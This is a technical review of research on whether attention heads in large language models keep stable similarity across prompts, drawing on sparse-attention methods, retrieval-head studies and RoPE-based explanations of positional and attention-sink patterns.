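The default form of sharing therefore adds 0.35 points and saves about a tenth of a second. The gain depends on one task, Math.Find, which involves finding numbers in a long list. Its score rises from 25.14 to 30.00, while the average on the other nine tasks falls slightly, from 40.20 to 40.05. Peng and colleagues take the gain as confirmation that sharing matters, but differences of this size are hard to interpret, because even the version without sharing beats full attention, which it is supposed to approximate.

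The third row is somewhat better evidence. When highly sparse heads also share, the average on those nine tasks rises to 40.48. However, computation takes three seconds longer, and the paper doesn't estimate how much the scores would vary by chance.

Sharing is also limited. Typically only one to four heads in the whole model compute full attention, and each supplies the pattern for one group, so a given prompt uses at most about four groups. The default rule restricts sharing to heads with fairly broad attention, which excludes many of the heads with the most selective patterns.

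The check in step 3 makes it even harder to infer stability from accuracy. If two heads in a group stopped resembling each other on a new prompt, the second would fail the check and use the vertical-slash pattern, and the score might barely change. The check is sensible in a practical method, but a better test of stable similarity would be to measure how often heads pass it on each kind of text.

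### The most similar pairs on three datasets

In *Head-wise Shareable Attention for Large Language Models*, Cao, Yang and Zhao (2024) measured the cosine similarity between heads' attention patterns on English-French translation, commonsense questions and puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Pairs of heads that were alike on one dataset tended to be alike on the others, which is indirect evidence that the similarity is stable across inputs. Several pairs reached almost 0.99, and the most similar whole layers reached about 0.90.

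For Llama2-7B, they also ranked pairs of heads separately by how similar their query and key matrices are and by how similar their attention patterns are on a given dataset. The pairs at the top of the two rankings matched completely for translation and the pronoun puzzles, and by 91.3 per cent for the commonsense questions.

The weight list is the same for all three datasets. It completely matches the attention lists for translation and pronoun puzzles, so those two lists must also match each other. The same pairs therefore ranked highest for two quite different kinds of text, and about nine in ten of them also did for a third.

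The result covers only the top of the ranking, and Cao and colleagues don't say how long their lists are. A sink would also inflate the scores most at the top. Pairs like the two heads in the earlier sink example, which had a cosine similarity of 0.99 despite opposite preferences, would lead the list on every dataset. They did not remove the sink, so they may have measured heads that are consistently inactive together.

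They then made similar heads share weights by giving the head in the later layer the query, key and value matrices of its counterpart in an earlier one. With 10 per cent of the attention parameters shared, Llama2-7B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 46.69 to 43.43. At 30 per cent it fell to 26.53, close to the 25 that guessing would give. Further training with a penalty for differences between the paired heads' weights raised that score to 33.36. These losses show that a high similarity score isn't enough to treat two heads as interchangeable. The heads' attention patterns may still have been similar, since copying the value matrix also changes what a head passes on.

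### Stable sparsity makes Jaccard scores stable

Part of the consistency in Peng and colleagues' matrices could arise because some heads consistently need more tokens than others. In *S-HPLB*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens each head in Llama-3.1-8B must keep to retain 90 per cent of its attention. The number varied with the text, but heads that needed many tokens relative to the others on one task also did so on other tasks and at other text lengths.

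They used this to fix each head's share of the computing budget in advance. On RULER, a long-context test, the model scored 75.86 on average, against 76.38 with full attention. They also set the budgets using texts from RULER, so the result is better evidence that the budgets carry over between RULER's tasks than that they work on any text.

The measurement concerns single heads, but it has a direct effect on Jaccard overlap. Suppose one head keeps a fraction $a$ of the blocks, another keeps a fraction $b$, and both choose at random. Their expected overlap is roughly

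$$J \approx \frac{ab}{a+b-ab}$$

Two heads that each keep 80 per cent of the blocks would have a similarity score of about 0.67 by chance. Two that each keep 5 per cent would score about 0.03, and one of each kind would score about 0.05. These expected scores stay the same from text to text if each head keeps the same fraction of blocks. Heads that choose their blocks at random every time would therefore still produce a stable similarity matrix, with some entries well above 0.5.

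Real heads don't select blocks at random, and chance could not produce the matching staircases in layers 18, 22 and 25. But chance could explain some of the consistency in the matrices as a whole. Subtracting the chance value from each score, or comparing only heads that keep similar numbers of blocks, would show how much of that consistency chance does not explain.

There is some dispute about how stable the fractions are. In *Full Attention Strikes Back*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied heads that retrieve relevant material from far back in the text, and concluded that the number of tokens such a head needs depends on what it is retrieving. When the reading token was "Galápagos" in a long passage, one head needed about 8,000 tokens to cover 90 per cent of its attention. For a question about a single hidden fact, two tokens covered 96.6 per cent.

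The two findings are probably compatible. Zhou and colleagues looked at individual reading tokens, while Liu and colleagues set one budget per head for a whole type of text, which smooths out differences between tokens. A matrix averaged over many tokens could be much steadier than the relation between the same two heads at any one token.

### Newer models

Zhou and colleagues do find that largely the same heads handle retrieval whatever the input. To identify these heads, they place the same short passage near the start and at the end of a long document and measure how much attention each head sends from the second copy to the first. They use one document to choose the top 15 per cent of heads. Their experiments use two versions of Qwen3-30B, a more recent and larger model than Llama-3-8B.

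However, two heads can have the same role without having similar patterns. Heads A and B from the example about Aunt Sally would both count as heads that retrieve names, but their patterns differed on the sentence about Tom. If similarity were stable, we would expect a stable list of retrieval heads, but the list could also stay the same while the similarities between the heads on it changed considerably.

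Other studies of recent models disagree about how much heads differ. *Less Is More* (2025) reports that when Qwen3-8B works on competition mathematics, the roughly 4,000 tokens that matter most to each head overlap substantially, both within key-value groups and across all 32 heads in a layer. This overlap persists as the model writes. *ProxyAttn* also reports that, except in the first layer, heads mostly focus on the same tokens and differ mainly in how sparse their attention is.

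*VSPrefill*, by contrast, shows strong differences between key-value groups, and its example patterns also change with the prompt. The two studies may disagree because they compare heads at different levels of detail. In the example plotted in *Less Is More*, the model has written about 20,000 tokens, so a selection of 4,000 is large. Two heads can share most of such a selection and still give their highest weights to different tokens.

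Peng and colleagues claim that some heads resemble each other, others do not, and this division persists across inputs. Similarity could also be stable without such a division. If nearly all heads attended to the same tokens, every pair would score high on every text, and no head would resemble some heads much more than others. The correlation between the similarity matrices for two texts could even be low, because the small differences between pairs would be mostly noise.

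*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a few other heads, mostly in the same layer, are often enough to predict a head's keys, the vectors that help determine its attention pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, five other heads explain about 76 per cent of the variance on ordinary web text, and the fit is often better on school mathematics problems. However, the best predictors may differ between the two kinds of text, and heads with predictable keys don't necessarily have similar attention patterns.

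Bian and colleagues correlated BERT's full similarity matrices from different sets of texts, but none of these later studies does the same for a current model. For Llama and Qwen models, the claim that the same heads stay similar to each other while their attention patterns change still rests mainly on Peng and colleagues' plots.

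## When does the similarity between heads change?

*CHAI* (Agarwal, Acun and colleagues, 2024) found that the groups of similar heads vary with the prompt, and that a model loses accuracy if it uses the same groups for every prompt. This is nearly the opposite of what Peng and colleagues concluded. Other researchers have since described heads that behave differently between texts, or even between generated tokens. Most of these later findings are compatible with stable similarity, because they concern what single heads do rather than how similar heads are to each other.

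Two heads can stay similar while their attention patterns and levels of activity change, as long as both heads change together. Suppose both retrieve a name in one text but attend mostly to the first token in another, which contains no names. They are less active in the second text, but still similar. Their similarity would change only if one head kept retrieving while the other attended mostly to the first token.

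### Heads whose type of pattern depends on the input

*MInference 1.0* assigns each head a pattern type in advance, either A-shape (the first tokens plus a local window), vertical-slash or block-sparse (scattered blocks). For each prompt, it then only has to work out where the lines or blocks go. Two later methods do not assume that a head keeps its type.

*FlexPrefill* (Lai, Lu and colleagues, 2025) chooses between two types for every head on every prompt. It computes how a head's attention from the last 128 tokens is spread over blocks of earlier tokens. It also estimates this distribution with less computation, using the average query and average key of each block. If the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two distributions is below 0.1, the method labels the head "query-aware" and uses the estimate to select blocks for the whole prompt. Otherwise, it gives the head a vertical-slash pattern.

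These labels describe how well an approximation works, which is not quite the same as the shape of a pattern. Lai and colleagues show a query-aware head that still has a vertical-slash pattern. They also find that most heads get the vertical-slash label and that query-aware heads are mainly in the first layer. The choice of type hardly matters for Llama-3.1-8B, which scores 89.18 on RULER when each head's type is chosen and 89.10 when every head uses vertical-slash. *MInference 1.0* scores 85.42 on the same test, so most of the improvement must come from something else, probably letting the number of selected tokens vary with the prompt.

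*RouteSparse* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) provides somewhat better evidence that a head's best type varies. The method picks a type and a computing budget for each head and each segment of the prompt, and computes full attention where no sparse option looks safe. On Llama-3.1-8B with prompts of 128,000 tokens, it loses 0.2 points on RULER compared with full attention, while fixed types lose 1.6. When the test texts also differ in subject and length from the texts used to choose the fixed types, it loses 2.0 points and fixed types lose 6.4.

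Some of this advantage comes from the fallback to full attention. Without the fallback, the RULER score drops from 84.5 to 83.9, compared with 83.1 for fixed types. The remaining 0.8 points reflect changes of both type and budget, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often a head switches type. How much fixed types lower the score seems to depend heavily on the set-up. On the same model and at the same length, Lai and colleagues measured a loss of 20 points for *MInference 1.0*.

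*From Rigid to Dynamic* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts heads by entropy, a measure of how widely a head spreads its attention. A head is "rigid" if its entropy stays below 0.00001 in every segment of a text, which means that practically all its attention from each segment goes to one place. Otherwise, it is "dynamic". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same head can be rigid on one text and dynamic on another. A single segment above the threshold makes a head dynamic, so some of these switches may reflect very small changes in attention.

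If similar heads often switched type separately, their similarity would change as well. None of the three studies checks whether they switch together.

### Heads that retrieve at one step and not at the next

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, tracked attention heads token by token as a model generated an answer. They hid a sentence containing a random "magic word" in a long document and asked the model for the word. They counted a head as retrieving at a given step if the token it attended to most was in the hidden sentence and matched the token the model generated. Earlier work had averaged over many texts to produce a fixed list of retrieval heads. Lin and colleagues compared the heads retrieving at each step with the top 20 on such a list.

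| Model | Average number retrieving per step | Heads that retrieve at least once | Jaccard overlap with fixed top 20 | Jaccard overlap between consecutive steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7 | 149 of 672 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 176 of 768 | 0.18 | 0.51 |

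When they lengthened the list from 20 heads to 100, the overlap for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.35 to 0.12. They concluded that even a broad fixed list misses most of the heads that retrieve at a given step.

In Llama-3.1-8B, retrieval at a typical step draws on a fairly stable pool of about a tenth of the heads, although which heads in the pool are active changes from step to step. The measured Jaccard overlap is only 0.124, but Jaccard overlap can't be high when one set is much larger than the other. If all the retrieving heads, an average of 13.0 per step, were on the list of 100, the average overlap would be 0.13. The measured value is close to that maximum, so nearly all the heads that retrieve at a typical step are on the list. The same calculation gives a similar result for the other four models.

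The overlap between consecutive steps also understates continuity, partly because the number of retrieving heads varies (its standard deviation in Llama-3.1-8B is 7.7). If 5 heads retrieve at one step, and the same 5 plus 15 others retrieve at the next, the overlap is only 0.25. Heads are also classified as either retrieving or not, so a small change in attention can lower the overlap. A head that puts 0.41 of its attention on the right token and 0.40 on the first token counts as retrieving, but a head with those weights reversed does not.

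Changes in which heads retrieve are partly predictable. Lin and colleagues trained a small network to predict, from the model's final hidden state, which heads are retrieving at the same step. It reached F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

They then tested whether the model needs these particular heads. At each step, they ran the model once to find the retrieving heads, disabled them, and generated the token again. For comparison, they disabled a similar number of heads from the top of the fixed list, or random heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling the heads that were retrieving at that moment ruined the answers for almost every document length and position of the hidden sentence. Disabling the other heads did much less damage. In another test, with 5,000-token documents, accuracy fell from 1 to 0 as the number of disabled retrieving heads rose to 20. Other heads started retrieving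 in their place, including several from the fixed top 20, but they could not make up for the loss.

The comparison is slightly biased against the fixed list. The first intervention can disable every head found attending to the right token, while disabling the same number from a list leaves some of those heads running. The experiment shows that the model depends on the heads attending to the right token at that moment, but not that a fixed list describes them badly.

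Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DySCO*, had more success with a fixed set. They used 1 to 2 per cent of a model's heads, identified on a single question-answering dataset, for a range of other tasks. In one task, Qwen3-8B has to trace a path through a long list of links. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, the model's accuracy on single steps fell from over 90 per cent to about 20 per cent. The chosen heads usually still ranked the correct link among the top 5 per cent, but the share of attention they gave it dropped sharply. Many of these heads would probably not count as retrieving under Lin and colleagues' stricter definition. This analysis covers only the second of four links in the path, so it shows more about robustness to length than about changes between steps.

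Lin and colleagues did not compare heads with each other, but their results imply that the similarity between two heads can change from one token to the next. Suppose two heads both retrieve at one step, but only one of them retrieves at the next. At the first step, they both give their highest weight to a copy of the same token. At the second, they no longer both do. Given the overlaps in the table, this almost certainly happens often, though the similarity may be steady on average over a whole text.

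### Groups of similar heads that vary with the prompt

Agarwal and colleagues directly compared the heads within LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-33B and OPT-66B, older models in which every head has its own keys. In one layer of LLaMA-7B, the 32 heads formed three clusters on a sample sentence: heads 12 and 26, heads 20 and 25, and the remaining 28. Within each cluster, the heads' attention weights had correlations above 0.95.

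They then averaged the correlations between heads over 1,024 texts from C4, a collection of web pages, and compared the averages with the correlations on one randomly chosen text. Both showed little correlation in the first layer and more in later layers, but they differed in which heads correlated. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that a method for grouping heads has to take the prompt into account. Their method, CHAI, does so in three steps:

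1. Before the model is in use, the researchers choose the number of clusters for each layer, based on the 1,024 texts. This number never changes.
2. On a new prompt, the model runs every head in full for the first five tokens. A clustering algorithm then groups the heads in each layer by their attention on those tokens.
3. From then on, the model computes queries and keys for only one head in each cluster, and the other heads use its attention pattern. Every head keeps its own values.

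The clusters can stay fixed after step 2 because, within a single text, heads rarely change cluster after the fifth token. To test whether choosing clusters for each prompt helps, Agarwal and colleagues also built a version that uses the clusters from the 1,024 texts for every prompt. They tested both versions on five sets of questions about common sense, school science and short passages. The table shows the change in accuracy from the unmodified model, in percentage points.

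| Model | Clusters | PIQA | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | BoolQ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Fixed | −4.0 | −4.3 | −3.7 | −2.5 | −0.8 | −3.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | Per prompt | −2.0 | −3.2 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −1.1 |
| LLaMA-33B | Fixed | −0.5 | −0.2 | −1.3 | −3.7 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| LLaMA-33B | Per prompt | 0 | −0.14 | −0.21 | +0.9 | −0.04 | +0.1 |
| OPT-66B | Fixed | −1.35 | −1.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
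| OPT-66B | Per prompt | −0.15 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

(The paper gives the largest loss with per-prompt clusters as 3.2 points in one place and 3.7 in another. The results support 3.2.)

Per-prompt clusters did better in all fifteen comparisons. This is good evidence against the strongest form of Peng and colleagues' claim, that similarity stays consistent "regardless of the specific input or task". Their method doesn't fully rely on that claim, since its runtime check lets a head leave its group on any prompt.

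It is harder to say how much the relations change. A head either belongs to a cluster or doesn't, so it can change cluster even when its similarities have barely changed. If a head has a correlation of 0.96 with one cluster and 0.95 with another on one prompt, and the reverse on the next, it switches clusters although the similarity matrix is almost the same. Agarwal and colleagues don't report how many heads change cluster between prompts, or how strongly the similarity matrices for different prompts correlate.

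The modest losses with fixed clusters don't show that the clusters are mostly stable, either. In layer 18 of LLaMA-7B, most heads typically fall into one large cluster. Suppose that cluster contained 26 of the 32 heads on every prompt, chosen at random each time. For any two prompts, an average of about 21 heads would be in the cluster both times, so a fixed grouping would look right for most heads even though the groups were random.

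Attention sinks may also be involved. Agarwal and colleagues did not remove the first token before computing correlations, and many heads attend to it in their LLaMA-7B example. Because the clustering uses only five tokens, it may largely separate inactive heads, which attend mostly to the first token, from active ones. The clusters would then vary because different heads are inactive on different prompts. That would be a real change in which heads are alike, but it would show little about whether two heads attend to the same things when both are active.

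Even heads in the same cluster are not interchangeable. When the heads in each cluster of LLaMA-7B shared values as well as attention patterns, accuracy fell from 77.8 to 61.9 per cent on PIQA and from 47.0 to 41.3 per cent on ARC-Challenge.

### What could reconcile the results

The similarity could look stable in one study and variable in another for at least four reasons. Researchers have directly tested only one of these, the difference between prefilling and generation.

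Bian and colleagues correlated averaged matrices, which can hide variation between single prompts. CHAI groups heads separately for each prompt, so it can benefit from that variation. This difference can't explain the whole conflict, because Peng and colleagues took their groups from a single example and applied them to other tasks. Agarwal and colleagues came closest to testing this explanation when they compared one text with an average of 1,024, but one text will differ from an average by chance alone. A proper test would compare many single texts with each other, both on the same subject and on different subjects.

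Peng and colleagues compare the blocks of tokens that heads select, while Agarwal and colleagues correlate the heads' attention weights. Comparing blocks can miss small differences. With blocks of 128 tokens, for example, two heads that attend to tokens 50 places apart will select the same block about 61 per cent of the time. Two heads could therefore become less similar in the individual tokens they attend to while still selecting similar blocks. Neither group applied both measures to the same heads and prompts.

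**Prefilling and generation.** Peng and colleagues studied heads while the model reads a prompt, and Lin and colleagues studied them while it writes an answer. *HShare* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the two phases in LLaMA2-7b-chat. It measures how much the heads in layer 8 agree on which tokens matter most, and the similarity matrices for the two phases look much the same. So do the matrices that compare whole layers. The evidence is again visual, and the comparison of heads covers only one layer. The method also always counts the first and most recent tokens as important, so if the matrices include these tokens, some of the agreement is automatic.

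Even so, the result makes it less likely that the difference between reading and writing explains the conflict. Wu and colleagues rely on this result when they decide which heads will share a selection of tokens after prefilling and keep that plan throughout generation. But they make a new plan for each batch of prompts to keep the sharing accurate, which is closer to CHAI's approach than to fixed groups.

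Models differ in how alike their heads are. In tests on RULER with 128,000 tokens, *ProxyAttn* could use one representative head to estimate which blocks matter to all 32 heads in a layer of a Llama model, but it needed about four such heads for a Qwen model. The average benefit of per-prompt clusters in CHAI also varies, from 2.0 points for LLaMA-7B to 0.9 for OPT-66B.

No one has yet tested whether the similarity is also more stable in some models than in others. Agarwal and colleagues used models without shared keys and mostly short questions, while Peng and colleagues used newer models with shared keys and much longer texts. Their results could differ because of the models, the length of the texts or both. Comparing fixed and per-prompt clusters on Llama-3-8B, with short and long texts, would help separate these explanations.

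## How much is explained by heads that attend by position or to the first token?

Two heads that both attend to the previous token, or both attend to the first token, will be equally similar on every text. This is the simplest explanation of stable similarity, and it certainly applies to some heads. How much of the similarity it explains depends on how many heads follow these patterns, and how strictly.

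### From RoPE to a fixed curve

Let $q_i^{(l)}$ be the $l$-th pair of coordinates in the query of token $i$ before RoPE rotates it, $k_j^{(l)}$ the same pair in the key of token $j$, and $\theta_l$ the angle by which RoPE turns that pair per token. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d}$, the attention logit is

$$\sum_l \|q_i^{(l)}\|\,\|k_j^{(l)}\|\cos\big(\theta_l(i-j)+\varphi_l(i,j)\big)$$

where $\varphi_l(i,j)$ is the angle between the two pairs before rotation. The content of the tokens affects only the lengths and the angles $\varphi_l(i,j)$. Their distance affects only the term $\theta_l(i-j)$.

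Cheng and colleagues studied heads with a slash pattern, meaning that their attention concentrates at a fixed distance back from each token. They found that the queries or keys of such a head, and sometimes both, are near rank-one, which means that they point in almost the same direction for every token. Their lengths also vary little. If this holds for both queries and keys, the lengths and angles become constants of the head, and the logit reduces to

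$$\sum_l A_l\cos\big(\theta_l(i-j)+\varphi_l\big)$$

Each head then has a fixed curve, made of waves, that assigns a logit to every distance. The slash appears at the distance where the waves peak together.

Cheng and colleagues analyse heads one at a time, but their formula can also be used to compare pairs. All the heads in a model use the same $\theta_l$, so two heads with similar amplitudes $A_l$ and phases $\varphi_l$ have similar curves and must produce similar patterns on any input, even if they are in different layers and have quite different weights. If the two curves, after division by $\sqrt{d}$, never differ by more than $\delta$, the overlap score of the heads is at least $1-\tanh(\delta/2)$. For $\delta = 0.2$, the score is at least 0.90. This result for pairs is an inference from the paper, and Cheng and colleagues did not test it.

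### An example with two frequencies

Take three heads with only two pairs of coordinates each. RoPE turns the first pair by 90° per token and the second by 30°. The amplitudes and phases are invented, and the amplitudes already include the division by $\sqrt{d}$:

- Head C has amplitudes 3 and 2, and phases −90° and −30°.
- Head D has amplitudes 2.8 and 2.2, and phases −80° and −30°.
- Head E has the same amplitudes as C, but phases of −180° and −60°.

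The table shows how the last token of a six-token text spreads its attention.

| Distance back | Logit in C | Weight in C | Weight in D | Weight in E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| 3 | −2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The sum of the two waves in head C clearly favours distance 1, which neither wave would do alone. The fast wave peaks equally at distances 1 and 5, and the slow wave gives distances 0, 1 and 2 nearly the same logit (1.73, 2 and 1.73).

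Heads C and D overlap by 0.96, and C and E by 0.08. These numbers would be the same for any six tokens, because the calculation doesn't depend on what the tokens are. In a longer text, C's curve would repeat every 12 tokens, so distance 13 would score as high as distance 1. Real heads have 64 or more pairs, whose waves don't line up again so neatly.

### How well real heads fit the formula

Cheng and colleagues looked for slash patterns in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They ran each model on 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens from LongBench v2, a set of tests on long documents, and averaged the attention that each head gives to tokens at each distance back. They left out the first four tokens, which attract unusually high attention. They counted a head as slash-dominant if its average for some distance was at least 0.1, compared with about 0.0015 if attention were spread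 evenly.

All three models have heads that attend by position, at distances from 0 (the token itself) to 4. To test whether these heads depend on meaning, Cheng and colleagues repeated the measurement on 500 prompts of 6,000 randomly chosen tokens. Most heads kept at least half of their original score, and many exceeded it.

They also measured how close the queries and keys are to rank-one. The measure is the first singular value's share of the total, which is the fraction of the vectors' combined squared length that lies along a single direction. A share of 1 means that all the vectors lie on one line. Here are some of the heads, with layers and heads numbered from 0:

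| Head | Distance | Score on documents | Score on random tokens | Query share | Key share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 0, head 7 | 1 | 0.904 | 0.999 | 0.888 | 0.942 |
| Gemma, layer 26, head 3 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.775 | 0.726 |
| Llama, layer 1, head 20 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.749 | 0.978 | 0.838 |
| Llama, layer 14, head 26 | 1 | 0.516 | 0.701 | 0.965 | 0.788 |
| Qwen, layer 18, head 7 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.703 |
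| Qwen, layer 0, head 6 | 1 | 0.655 | 0.572 | 0.912 | 0.999 |
| Qwen, layer 6, head 15 | 4 | 0.114 | 0.049 | 0.898 | 0.919 |

In each model, the average share over slash-dominant heads exceeds 0.9 for queries or for keys, but not always for both. A key share of 0.703 corresponds to a typical angle of about 33° between a key and the common direction, so keys can still vary considerably with content. If only the queries are constant, the logit still depends on the token being read and its distance. But the Qwen head with this share attends only to the current token, presumably because its peak is high enough that differences between keys don't matter.

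In other heads, the text does matter. If distance alone set the pattern, a head would score the same on documents and on random tokens, but the score of head 20 in layer 1 of Llama more than doubles between the two, from 0.333 to 0.749. Cheng and colleagues are right that the slash doesn't depend on meaningful text, but the text must affect its strength, meaning how much attention goes to the previous token.

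Removing frequencies gives more direct support for the role of RoPE. Cheng and colleagues left about a tenth of the coordinate pairs unrotated, choosing them from the fast, medium or slow third. In head 15 of layer 21 in Qwen, the previous-token score fell from 0.699 to 0.114 when the unrotated pairs were fast, but only to 0.653 when they were medium and 0.693 when they were slow. The fast pairs mattered most overall, although in a few Gemma heads the choice of third made almost no difference.

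### How many pairs of heads this covers

The list of slash-dominant heads in Llama3-8B-Instruct contains about 100 of the model's 1,024 heads. About 3,000 pairs of these heads attend at the same distance, which is 0.6 per cent of all pairs in the similarity matrix. Even that figure may overstate how many pairs are similar because of position. Two heads that each give 0.1 of their attention to the previous token must overlap by at least 0.1, but the rest of their attention can go anywhere. At distance 1, only two heads in the model score above 0.5, and the third-highest score is 0.333.

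The heads are also unevenly distributed across layers. In the last layer, 18 of 32 heads in Llama and 12 of 16 in Gemma give at least a tenth of their attention to the current token. Position could therefore explain more of the similarity in some layers than in the model as a whole.

Cheng and colleagues also searched for peaks between 500 and 5,000 tokens back, with a much lower threshold of 0.001. Some heads have peaks at the same distances. In layer 24 of Qwen, six of the seven heads in one key-value group have peaks at both 880 and 2,294 tokens. There are also peaks at 2,294 tokens in layers 1 and 6.

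They do not discuss these matches, but the shared RoPE frequencies may explain them. Over 2,294 tokens, six of Qwen's seven fastest pairs come within about a tenth of a turn of completing a whole number of rotations. In every head, these pairs therefore give a token 2,294 places back nearly the same rotation as the current token. This illustrates how heads in different layers can match without having similar weights. However, the peaks contain well under 1 per cent of the attention, so they add almost nothing to a similarity score.

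### Why some queries and keys barely vary

The residual-stream vectors of different tokens are far from rank-one, and so are the query and key weight matrices. The near rank-one queries and keys must therefore come from how the vectors and matrices interact. Cheng and colleagues examined this in layer 0, where the input is each token's embedding, its vector before any attention, and found two different causes.

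In Gemma and Llama, the embeddings lie roughly on a cone, so they all have a similar component along one axis. The query and key matrices amplify this common component more than the differences between tokens. For example, suppose every embedding has length 1 along the axis and length 1 in directions that vary from token to token, so the common component accounts for half of the squared length. If a head multiplies that component by 10 and everything else by 1, it accounts for 100/101 of the squared length, and the resulting vectors form a matrix that is almost rank-one.

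The measurements fit this account better for Gemma than for Llama. Along the main direction that a slash-dominant head in layer 0 reads, the standard deviation across all tokens is 4 to 8 per cent of the mean in Gemma and 8 to 34 per cent in Llama. Along a random direction, the standard deviation is roughly ten times the mean in both models.

Qwen has a different cause, a learned bias that it adds to each query and key and that is the same for every token. In head 5 of layer 0, the token-dependent part of the key has an average length of 7.1, while the bias has a length of 466.6. The key is therefore nearly the same vector for every token. Lengths like these imply a first-singular-value share above 0.999, which agrees with the measurement. (One sentence in the paper's main text reverses the comparison, but the lengths listed in the appendix support the paper's conclusion.) The bias matters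 less for queries. In the same head, the query bias has a length of 8.5, compared with 6.3 for the token-dependent part.

A large bias explains well why a pattern would persist on nonsense text, since the bias doesn't depend on the text. But only 8 of the roughly 100 slash-dominant heads in Llama are in layer 0. In later layers, the input to a head depends on the preceding text, and Cheng and colleagues don't establish why queries and keys remain so uniform there.

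They also prove that a simplified two-layer transformer learns to attend to the previous token when trained on a suitable task. The proof assumes that all embeddings share a common component, that the first layer can use only this component to decide where to attend, and that the RoPE waves add up to a sharp peak. This confirms that the conditions are sufficient for a slash pattern, but the model has little freedom to learn anything else in its first layer.

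### Queries that change slowly

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Attention Patterns Exist*, propose a broader theory called TAPPA. It requires only that a head's query changes little from one token to the next, whereas Cheng and colleagues look for queries that are nearly constant throughout. Their measure, query self-similarity, is high when queries at nearby positions are alike. They argue that heads with high self-similarity have predictable patterns, while attention jumps around the text in heads with low self-similarity, such as retrieval heads.

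Four theorems describe the predictable patterns:

| Pattern | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical lines | Consecutive queries are close, keys stay fixed, and one slowly rotating pair of coordinates dominates | The logit for an earlier token barely changes from one reading token to the next |
| Diagonals | Consecutive queries are close, and so are neighbouring keys | The logit barely changes when both tokens move one place along |
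| Evenly spaced diagonals | There is a diagonal pattern, and one pair of coordinates dominates | The lines repeat every $2\pi/\theta$ tokens, where $\theta$ is the angle that pair turns per token |
| Repeating structure | Queries and keys nearly repeat every $L$ tokens, and the dominant pair turns an almost whole number of times in $L$ tokens | The pattern repeats every $L$ tokens |

The second theorem is the easiest to compare with Cheng and colleagues' account. Suppose one token has the query $q$ and an earlier one has the key $k$, while the tokens just after them have the query $q+u$ and the key $k+v$. Both pairs of tokens are the same distance apart, so the same rotation $R$ applies to each, and the logit changes by

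$$(q+u)^\top R\,(k+v)-q^\top R\,k=u^\top R\,(k+v)+q^\top R\,v$$

If consecutive queries differ by at most $\varepsilon$, neighbouring keys do too, and no query or key is longer than a fixed bound, the logit changes by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$.

This bound applies to a single step. Over 100 steps, the total change could be 100 times as large, so a head can meet the condition and still have a different pattern at the end of a text than at the start. Its patterns can also differ between two texts, even if they change smoothly within each. Two heads with matching curves will match on every text if their queries and keys are nearly constant, but slow change in the queries and keys guarantees only that each head's pattern changes gradually.

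Many heads also don't meet the condition very well. Average self-similarity is about 0.80 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.86 in Qwen2.5-7B. For two queries of equal length, a cosine similarity of 0.80 means their difference is 63 per cent as long as either query. At 0.99, the difference is still 14 per cent. The theorems can therefore be useful for the smoothest heads, but not very useful for an average one.

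Yang and colleagues also try to prove that predictable patterns require high self-similarity. Let $q_t$ be the query of token $t$, and $a_{t,j}$ the logit that token $t$ gives to token $j$. Their proposition states that

$$\max_j|a_{t+1,j}-a_{t,j}|\ \ge\ c_1\|q_{t+1}-q_t\|-c_2$$

so a large change in the query should force a large change in at least one logit. With the constants in their proof, however, the right-hand side is positive only if the change is more than twice as long as the current query. That can't happen unless the next query is longer than the current one. For queries of roughly equal length, the proposition therefore rules nothing out, and the link between low self-similarity and erratic patterns rests on their observations.

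Some of these observations come from altering a single head whose consecutive queries have a cosine similarity of 0.99. With RoPE, the head has a clean diagonal pattern. Without RoPE, a rough diagonal remains, along with vertical streaks. Keeping RoPE but shuffling the queries in time lowers the similarity to 0.97 and adds many scattered spots to the diagonal.

These results suggest that position alone doesn't fully explain even a very regular head. Some of its diagonal attention pattern comes from the content of nearby tokens. If all the queries were identical and all the keys were identical, shuffling the queries would change nothing, and switching off RoPE would leave attention perfectly even.

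Heads keep nearly the same ranking by self-similarity on school mathematics problems and on a dataset of conversations, which is the result most relevant to stable similarity. Llama's average self-similarity differs by only about 0.01 between the two, and Qwen's by about 0.07. Whether a head has smooth queries therefore seems to depend largely on the model. Liu and colleagues found the same sort of regularity in the number of tokens each head needs. Both findings are limited because two heads can be predictable and still attend to different places.

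### Heads that rest on the first token

A logit that depends only on distance can't produce an attention sink at the start of the text, because the first token gets further away as the text goes on. The logit must also depend on that token's key. In models that begin every text with the same special token, each head computes the same key for it in every text. The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so at each layer its residual-stream vector doesn't depend on the text that follows. The sink can therefore vary only with the queries, the distance and the other tokens that compete for attention.

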